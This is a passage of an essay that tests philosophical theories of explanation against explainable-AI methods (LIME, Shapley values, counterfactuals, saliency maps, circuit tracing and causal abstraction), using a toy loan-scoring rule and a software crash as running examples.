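A drug trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how it works. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism. A mechanism, in their account, consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a certain starting state to a certain end state. In protein synthesis, for example, the entities include ribosomes and strands of RNA, and the activities include binding and moving along the strand.

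The crash has an explanation of this kind. One module fetches the credit record and passes the number of months to a second module, which divides by it. The processor signals an error, and the operating system stops the program because nothing in the code handles that error. The refusal also passes through a series of parts, from the module that fetches the records, through the model and the comparison with 1.5, to the printer. Creel observes that nobody can give such an explanation without access to the parts, so a person who sees only inputs and outputs is in the same position as the researchers in the drug trial. Many mechanists would therefore not accept a formula as an explanation merely because it matches a network's outputs. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reports that newer mechanists oppose the view that a computational model can explain something without making any claim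 about the mechanisms behind it.

The parts of the scoring model are less obvious. Erasmus and colleagues say the network could be described as a single box, as units and connections, or as hardware circuits. They prefer units and connections, since mechanistic descriptions usually stop at a level that people in the field consider unproblematic. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for a separate and more ambitious project, in which researchers look for mechanisms that show how a trained system works as a whole.

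Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver called a famous model of the nerve impulse a mere "mechanism sketch" because it left out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason to agree with them when it objects to Salmon's earlier account, which explains an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it. When a gas expands into a larger container, nobody can trace the 6 × 10²³ molecules. But even a complete record of their paths would omit the important fact that countless other paths would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, an execution trace of the crash may list millions of instructions, but it doesn't show that the program would still have crashed if almost all of them had been different, as long as the record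 was empty.

### Few patterns, many facts

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in the 1980s proposed that scientists explain things by unifying them. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes Kitcher's approach as global and top-down, in contrast to the mechanists' approach. Kitcher thought of a theory as a stock of argument patterns, which are arguments with blanks and instructions for filling them in. A theory unifies well if a few patterns yield many conclusions and the instructions strictly limit what can go in the blanks. Newton's laws unify well because the same few formulas cover planets, tides and cannonballs.

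This account explains a series of crashes better than a single crash. If forty crashes in two years all came from code that divided by a count without checking for zero, one pattern covers all forty, and engineers know what to look for in other code. The toy rule also unifies, since one short formula settles every application.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, argues that trained networks don't provide unifying explanations. The mammogram network has a huge number of weights, each of which is a separate premise, and joining them into one sentence would not reduce their number. Prasetya adds that the network yields conclusions only about breast images. This point seems weak, since the toy rule yields conclusions only about loans and still explains them rather well.

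The point about the number of premises is harder to answer. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the weights, like the masses of planets, are only values that fill the blanks in a short pattern (multiply, add, pass the result on). But the masses change from one solar system to the next, while the weights stay the same for every image and distinguish this network from one of the same design that recognises dogs, so they seem to function as laws. Prasetya concludes that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

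Kitcher's account also has trouble with the direction of explanation. Kitcher replied to the flagpole case that a single pattern, which traces the size of things to how they originated and changed, already covers flagpoles, mountains and stars, so a pattern that derives size from shadows would lengthen the list without adding conclusions. But Newton's laws allow the planets' present positions to be derived from their future ones as easily as the reverse. Both sets of derivations are equally unified, yet we normally think that earlier positions explain later ones and not the other way round.

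### Why this rather than that?

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the information needed to answer it depends on the context. On his account, a why-question has three parts: a fact, a contrast class (the alternatives that did not happen) and a relevance relation (the kind of information the questioner wants, such as a cause or a function). A good answer is true and favours the fact over the alternatives.

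"Why did the program crash tonight, when it ran last night?" has the answer that tonight's batch included an empty record. "Why did it crash rather than skip that applicant?" has the answer that nobody wrote a check for empty records. The refusal varies in the same way:

- A neighbour with the same income and no missed payments scored 1.6 and got a loan. The difference is the missed payment.
- A colleague who earns 55 thousand and has also missed one payment scored 1.7 and got a loan. The difference is income.

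Each answer is correct for its own question and useless for the other.

Van Fraassen went further and imagined that someone built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would have a certain length. He claimed that, in that context, the shadow explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. They also objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so that with a suitable relation of "astral influence" the positions of the planets would explain the time of a person's death. In the same way, a bank could explain the refusal by the applicant's address.

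Van Fraassen can answer that accepted science rules out astral influence, just as the code rules out the address. But then facts about what depends on what separate good answers from bad ones, and Woodward's account describes those facts better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the traditional accounts can easily accept contrasts, which specify more exactly what needs explaining. For most questions about software, it seems best to frame the question as van Fraassen does and test the answer as Woodward does.

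### Choosing what to leave out

Scientists often lack an explanation because they haven't found the laws, but this is almost never the problem with a program. The chip's maker publishes what each instruction does, and a neural network runs on ordinary arithmetic. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for such systems. People who ask for an explanation of software usually need someone to choose the right level of description and the right contrast, which means leaving out nearly all the detail.

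Michael Strevens has proposed a procedure for this. It starts with everything that influenced the event, described in terms of fundamental physics, and removes or weakens each premise as far as possible while the event still follows. What remains is what made the difference. If the question is only why a window broke, the rock's exact path is removed. With software, one can start from the trace instead of physics. In the toy case, an income of 40 thousand can be weakened to "under 50 thousand" and one missed payment to "at least one", because any applicant who fits that description scores below 1.5.

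It may not be possible to summarize a large trained model this way, because the applicants it refuses may have no description much shorter than the model itself. Zerilli notes that David Marr expected something similar in psychology, where some phenomena depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Even when no higher level of description helps, a narrower contrast, such as one between two applicants, still can. If the two differ in only three of a thousand inputs, any difference between their results must come from those three, however complicated the model is.

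### Purposes and reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, but ball bearings are round because people designed them to roll. Dennett also described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the parts are for, as when someone predicts how a chainsaw will work from a diagram of it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which is by far the easiest way to predict what a chess computer will do.

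The design stance suits designed software well. The module divides by the number of months to get an average, and its programmer assumed that every applicant has a credit history. The crash is a failure only in light of the module's purpose, since the processor did exactly what its rules require when a program divides by zero.

The scoring model is a harder case. Its developers had reasons for predicting default, for using certain records and perhaps for setting the cut-off at 1.5. Those reasons explain why the bank has this kind of model, but not why one missed payment takes 0.5 off the score in a trained version of the rule. One could compare training to natural selection and say that the 0.5 is there because values near it reduced the error. That would give the 0.5 a purpose without a designer. But training adjusts all the parameters together, so a single parameter in a large network may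 have no purpose of its own.

Zerilli thinks that an explanation that gives reasons is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, if it tracks how the system behaves. When a judge says that a sentence was lenient because the offender seemed remorseful, people don't ask what happened in the judge's brain. A similar explanation of an automated decision might be "the system treated the missed payment as a sign of risk". Critics want a more complete and faithful account of the system's underlying workings. The tracking condition partly answers them, because it excludes the bank's false letter about the address, which would lead people to expect loans that the system refuses.

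### How AI researchers took these ideas up

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) introduced many computer scientists to this literature. Miller argued that they had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings from them. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect an explanation to select one or two causes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also explain things to each other in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes.

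Miller illustrates the first finding with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, "because it has eight legs" is enough, and the eyes and wings don't matter. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist) had argued that such questions are usually easier to answer than a plain "why?", which calls for all the causes. The second finding helps with the excess of causes that Woodward's account allows. People choose causes partly by how abnormal they are, so engineers will mention the empty record and not the electricity supply.

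People often leave the contrast unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot is a reason both to open the door and to turn on the air conditioning. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be comparing the refusal with a neighbour's approval or with their own successful application last year, and the bank has to ask or guess which.

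Miller's findings describe which explanations people accept, and people also accept false ones. Miller suggests that if the goal is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. By that standard, the letter about the address could count as a success. The findings are therefore more useful for choosing among true answers than for deciding what counts as a true answer.

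Researchers followed some of this advice. *Selective Explanations* (2023) credits Miller with inspiring many contrastive and interactive techniques, and addresses selection, the property it describes as still missing. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) bases a method on van Fraassen's theory. It notes that AI researchers, unlike philosophers, need something an algorithm can compute and can manage without an exact definition of explanation.

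In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the field should aim at understanding instead of explanation. Traditional accounts require explanations to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a single decision by an opaque network. Understanding can tolerate some falsehood. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but passengers understand the subway system better because of it. Understanding also requires more than knowing a fact. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Páez concludes that people need some grasp of the whole model to understand one decision, and recommends simplified models with clearly stated limits.

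Páez denies that true explanations of these networks are available, while Erasmus and colleagues say that they are available but hard to understand. One of Páez's reasons is that developers introduce randomness, for instance when they select data and train the network. But the training is over by the time the bank scores an applicant, and an engineer can trace the finished network's calculation. Erasmus and colleagues therefore seem to be right that a true derivation exists, though Páez also seems to be right that it wouldn't help the applicant.

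Another question is how false an explanation can be and still give understanding. Páez cites Duncan Pritchard's example of a person who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies that an engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. But Newton's errors are too small to matter for a bridge, whereas the person who blames vandals has the wrong cause. A simplified model of the bank's scoring could be accurate enough to give understanding, as Newton's physics is, but the letter about the address gives the wrong cause.

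Páez also corrects the many AI researchers who call an explanation "contrastive" when it tells people what would have to change to get a different result. "Why was I refused rather than accepted?" is a question about what happened, while "What would have got me accepted?" is about a hypothetical case. The answers may differ. The bank's true answer to the first might be the missed payment, while the only useful answer to the second is a higher income, because the applicant can't undo a missed payment.

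Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, find that AI researchers still largely overlook the philosophical accounts, and use examples from medicine to argue that no single account is enough. Emergency doctors look for a nearby cause that they can change at once, while doctors in preventive medicine look for distant causes such as habits and genes. A list of influential factors may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who must justify an intervention needs to know what it would change or how it would work. The bank's staff also need different kinds of explanation. The engineer on duty at night needs to know which record to remove, while the engineer who plans next year's maintenance needs to know the pattern behind forty crashes. The table lists the question that each account is best suited to answering.

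| Account | Question | The crash | The refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation from laws | Was this to be expected? | Yes: the code and the data entail a division by zero. | Yes: the rule gives 1.1, and the cut-off is 1.5. |
| Interventionism | What would have changed it? | A record at least one month long, or a check for zero. | An income of 50 thousand, or no missed payment. |
| Mechanism | How did it come about? | The record passed from module to module until the processor signalled an error. | Records, model, comparison, letter. The parts inside a trained network are in dispute. |
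| Unification | Does it belong to a wider pattern? | Yes, if other modules also divide without checking. | Yes for the toy rule. Prasetya says no for a large network. |
| Van Fraassen's account | Why this rather than that? | Tonight and not last night: the first empty record. | The applicant and not the neighbour: the missed payment. |
| Purpose and reasons | What is it for, and was it justified? | The module computes an average, and its author assumed that everyone has a credit history. | The bank wants to avoid defaults, but nobody chose the weights in a trained model. |

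## Do the explanations given for single AI decisions explain them?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a bank that refuses thousands of applicants a month cannot have an engineer study every refusal, but it can run a second program that takes the scoring model's output and produces reasons for it. Such an explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. Much of the debate concerns LIME, Shapley-value attribution and counterfactual explanation, three methods that can produce reasons without anyone having to understand the model's parameters.

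### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for models that are too complicated to describe as a whole. To fit its simple formula, g, LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, π measures how close each copy is to the original input, L measures how badly g matches f on the copies, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. In the usual version, g is a weighted sum of a few features, and L adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by the copy's closeness:

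L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

If f is the toy rule, LIME recovers the weights 0.04 and −0.5. Suppose instead that, in the bank's model, income above 45 thousand no longer raises the score. With one missed payment, our applicant scores 1.1 at an income of 40 and 1.3 at 45 or above. If only copies with incomes between 38 and 42 count, LIME gives a weight of 0.04 per extra thousand. If π is so wide that copies at 30, 40, 50 and 60 count equally, their scores are 0.7, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3, and the best straight line rises by only 0.02 per thousand. Each weight correctly summarises its neighbourhood, but the applicant could not learn from either that no income would get them a loan while the missed payment stays on the record.

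Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well g fits and showing the user the result.

Even a rough explanation can expose a serious fault. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94 percent of posts it had not seen, so developers who looked only at its accuracy would probably have trusted it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

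### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, one treats the features as players and the score as the winnings. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is what the features in S achieve without the others. In words, let the features join one at a time, note how much the score changes when feature i joins, and average this over all possible orders.

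Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based a popular method called SHAP on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the effects add up to the output, a missing feature has zero effect, and a feature's effect never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

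Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method must fill the gap with a value from somewhere else, such as a baseline applicant. For a linear rule like the toy one, the calculation is then very short. Each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. Our applicant has an income of 40, one missed payment and a score of 1.1:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of missed payment | Total difference |
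| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 60, no missed payment | 2.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Income 40, no missed payment | 1.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Income 30, no missed payment | 1.2 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Income is the main reason for the low score in the first row, irrelevant in the second, and a point in the applicant's favour in the third. Every row is a correct answer to a different question, because each baseline supplies a different contrast. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use.

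Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several existing methods differ mainly in this choice. Their example is a model that recommends hiring movers if and only if they are men. In the data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who is a good lifter, a variant called KernelSHAP assigns 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it assigns 0.05 to each, although the model ignores lifting, because it fills in a missing feature with values that are typical given the known ones. Knowing that an applicant lifts well implies that the applicant is male, so it raises the expected score just as if lifting had mattered. An auditor who saw these two equal shares could easily miss that the model selects on sex alone. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the contrast first, to suit the question, and reporting it along with the attribution.

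### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, a program searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who gets the desired score y′ and differs as little as possible from the real applicant x. It minimises

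λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and d measures the distance between the two applicants. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the desired one.

Our applicant could get either of two true counterfactuals, an income of 50 or a record with no missed payment. The first is a reason to look for a better-paid job, while the second is useful mainly if the missed payment is a mistake the applicant can dispute. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and a single counterfactual may serve only one of these aims.

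Which counterfactual is closest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Suppose this is 20 thousand for income and 1 for missed payments. A rise of 10 thousand then counts as 0.5 and removing the missed payment counts as 1, so the program reports the income. If the typical distance for income were 5 thousand, the same rise would count as 2 and the program would report the missed payment. How hard the applicant would find either change doesn't enter into it. (If more than half of the bank's applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is 0, and this formula, like the module that crashed, divides by zero.)

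The search can also return people who could not exist. The toy rule gives exactly 1.5 for someone with an income of 40 and 0.2 missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and their first search returned races such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many changes that would have altered the result.

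Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This seems right, but the bank still has to decide which ones to send.

### Testing the methods

Many explanations of image classifiers' decisions are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested such maps in two ways. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

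Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map.

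*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. When networks were trained to label only one of the two objects in each picture, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. The original result therefore doesn't show that Guided BackProp always fails, though it does show that a convincing map is poor evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the test, on a new image classifier, and the maps passed because they changed greatly when the weights were randomised. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted region.

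Two methods can explain the same output differently, which is a problem for practitioners. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval. They also compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

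Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite explanation method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the table above, income counts against the applicant in one row and in the applicant's favour in another, and both rows are correct. But software often prints the numbers without the baseline, so a data scientist who sees only "income: −0.8" and "income: +0.4" can't tell whether they answer different questions or one of them is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some of the confusion for practitioners, but two methods can both be misleading even when they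 agree.

### An impossibility theorem

Suppose the bank tells our applicant that income contributed −0.8 compared with someone who earns 60 thousand. The applicant will probably conclude that a small pay rise would help. Under the toy rule it would, since a rise of 2 thousand adds 0.08 to the score. But a second model could give the same scores at 40 and 60 thousand while lowering the score by 0.04 for each extra thousand from 40 to 42 and raising it steeply after that. The attribution would still be −0.8, because it depends only on the scores at 40 and 60, but the same pay rise would lower the applicant's score by 0.08.

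Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of case into a theorem. It covers attribution methods that are complete (the shares add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (if features don't interact, each one's share depends on that feature alone). SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must say whether raising a feature raises the score. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right when it does the specificity, and the worst-case chance of being right when it doesn't the sensitivity. If the model could be any member of a rich enough class, such as reasonably large neural networks, then

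specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the class combines that behaviour with that attribution.

The worst cases may never arise in practice for a bank's particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each, moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, and compared the real effects with those inferred from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on data in tables, but no method did on images. Linear models are an exception, which is why attributions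 work so well for the toy rule.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring each feature separately fails for these functions, but scoring the group as a whole can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues also point out a way around the problem, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. The bank could answer our applicant's question about income with twenty runs, one for each extra thousand up to 60. Harder questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing whether a model whose output changes only gradually with its inputs is sensitive to a group of ten features takes about 20,000 runs, for a detection rate above 90 percent with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Running the model 20,000 times may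 still be practical for a bank if each run takes a fraction of a second.

### Must these explanations be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) argues that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust either the explanation or the model.

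For Rudin, a formula does not necessarily explain a system's outputs even if it matches them perfectly. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores of COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race could predict the scores without describing how COMPAS computes them. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

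Saliency maps leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks nearly the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a model with three rules that anyone can check by hand. A learning algorithm found the rules in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those entries, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error on their forms.

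An explanation of a single decision can be correct. The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for those meant to replace the model everywhere, and most of the explanations in this section are much narrower. "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" is true, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once with that income. A Shapley value, if computed exactly, is a correct answer to a precise question about a baseline. But it can mislead an applicant who takes it as an answer to another question, such as whether a pay rise would help.

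Rudin's practical advice is more convincing, at least for the bank. Rudin reports that for tables of meaningful features, such as income and missed payments, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. The bank should at least build a readable model and compare the two before it pays for explanations of an unreadable one. The advice is harder to follow for photographs. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages there and that a readable model is much harder even to define. Mattioli and Pelillo, reviewing the debate in medicine in 2026, still find disagreement about whether doctors must give up accuracy for interpretability, though they cite recent interpretable models that match the best opaque ones.

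### Idealisations and deceptions

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations as idealisations in *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a 2022 conference talk. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion that helps people understand something, as when a physicist replaces sin θ with θ in the pendulum equation. Fleisher argues that an explanation should put people in a position to understand why a system made a decision, and that the simple models which LIME and similar methods produce can do this without perfectly matching the complicated model.

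This answers the complaint that explanations are false, but it could also excuse almost any falsehood. For example, a bank might call its letter about the applicant's address an idealisation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, therefore asks how to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations, and accepts that falsehood alone does not distinguish them, since scientists often distort things deliberately. The pendulum example suggests a two-part test. The distortion must not change the answer to the question being asked, and someone must be able to tell at what point it would change the answer. The physicist's idealisation passes both parts, because the error is tiny for small swings and the full equation shows how it grows.

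The letter about the address fails the first part, since moving house would not change the score. For the model in which the score stops rising with income above 45 thousand, LIME's figure of 0.04 per thousand passes if the applicant expects a rise of 2 thousand and fails if the applicant hopes to reach 50 thousand. ProPublica's formula may pass as a description of how scores differ between groups, but if Rudin is right, it fails as an account of which facts COMPAS uses. A Guided BackProp map that stays the same when the network's weights are random fails as an explanation of what that network has learned.

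Rudin's 10 percent objection concerns the second part of the test, because a user with a mostly correct explanation doesn't know when it is wrong. But the bank can find out by running its model on any applicant it chooses and checking whether the explanation predicted the result. Mattioli and Pelillo report that the philosopher Florian Boge and the bioinformatician Axel Mosig similarly want explanations in medical AI to be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. An attribution that nobody has tested against the model is better treated as a guess. The applicant usually can't run the model, so the bank would have to test the explanation.

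### The model and the world

All of this concerns why the model gave a particular score. The applicant may also want to know whether people with a missed payment really are more likely to default, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model wouldn't answer that.

In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argued that the second kind of question matters more when scientists use models to understand the world. In Sullivan's view, their understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, and much less by the network's inner complexity. Sullivan contrasts a network that classifies skin lesions, where medical research already connects the appearance of a lesion with cancer, with one said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, where the evidence for any such connection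 is weak. Both networks are opaque, but only the first helps anyone understand its subject. Similarly, if independent studies show that people who miss payments default more often, the bank has some grounds for using missed payments even if it can't follow the calculation.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, then not understanding the network does hinder understanding the phenomenon. Their reply seems right for an economist who wants to use the bank's model to find out why people default. Evidence about missed payments would support a connection the economist already suspected. But if the network had found a new connection, perhaps a combination of spending habits that precedes default, the economist would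 have to find out what it was before looking for evidence of it.

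## Does taking a neural network apart yield a mechanistic explanation?

If the bank's model penalises people born abroad, the engineer who has to remove the penalty needs to know which parts of the network produce it. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals don't show that. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network by identifying its internal parts and what they do.

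Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a network's parameters can measure and change every value in it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or the weather. But researchers still lack an algorithm that people can understand and that accurately describes how the network works. They risk producing a "just-so" story, an appealing algorithm that has nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

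### Finding parts and testing them

The method is to find candidate parts, change them, and check that the output changes as the proposed account predicts.

Most individual units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something people can name, such as a city or a rhyme. A circuit is a set of units or features, with the connections between them, that produces some behaviour.

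In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model (a network that continues a text piece by piece). The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they trained a "replacement model" to imitate part of the original network with more interpretable components, called features. It had 30 million features, few of them active at once. They labelled features by looking at texts that activated them. For each input, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which, and removed the minor features.

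Claude completed one input, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut and a path that led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and features for "capital" to Austin.

The graph described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

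### When does an algorithm explain a network?

According to the theory of causal abstraction, a high-level algorithm explains a network if swapping internal values in the network has the same effect as swapping the matching variables in the algorithm.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose someone thinks the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to S. Ordinary testing can't confirm this, because a network that added the last two numbers first would give the same totals.

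In the algorithm, the input (1, 3, 5) gives S = 4 and a total of 9, while (4, 5, 6) gives S = 9 and a total of 15. If we run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replace S with the 9 from the other run, the total is 9 + 5 = 14. To do the same to the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the value of the unit that supposedly holds S. Then we run it on (1, 3, 5), overwriting that unit with the recorded value. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis.

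If the output is something else, one swap may not reveal what the unit does hold. The table shows the output of the (1, 3, 5) run after the unit's value is replaced with its value from each of two other inputs.

| What the unit holds | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 5, 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First + second number | 14 | 14 |
| Second + third number | 12 | 13 |
| First number only | 12 | 12 |

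Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed swaps as a way to verify what internal values do. An older technique, probing, trains a small program to read a value such as S from the network's activity. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

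In symbols, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system (the network) and H is the high-level algorithm. An intervention i changes the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm. This must hold for every intervention that has a match. In the example, i overwrites the unit, ω(i) sets S to 9, and both sides include a total of 14.

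The translation τ is needed because a network may not store S in a single unit. Suppose one unit holds S + t and another holds S − t, where t is the third number. Neither unit holds S, but half the sum of their values equals S. Researchers usually allow only linear translations like this one, which multiply values by constants and add the results.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the three-number problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the model might have added none of the numbers, any one of the three pairs, or all three. The paper uses this case to illustrate algorithms that are only partly faithful to a network, and proposes combining several such algorithms.

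### How a language model added 36 and 59

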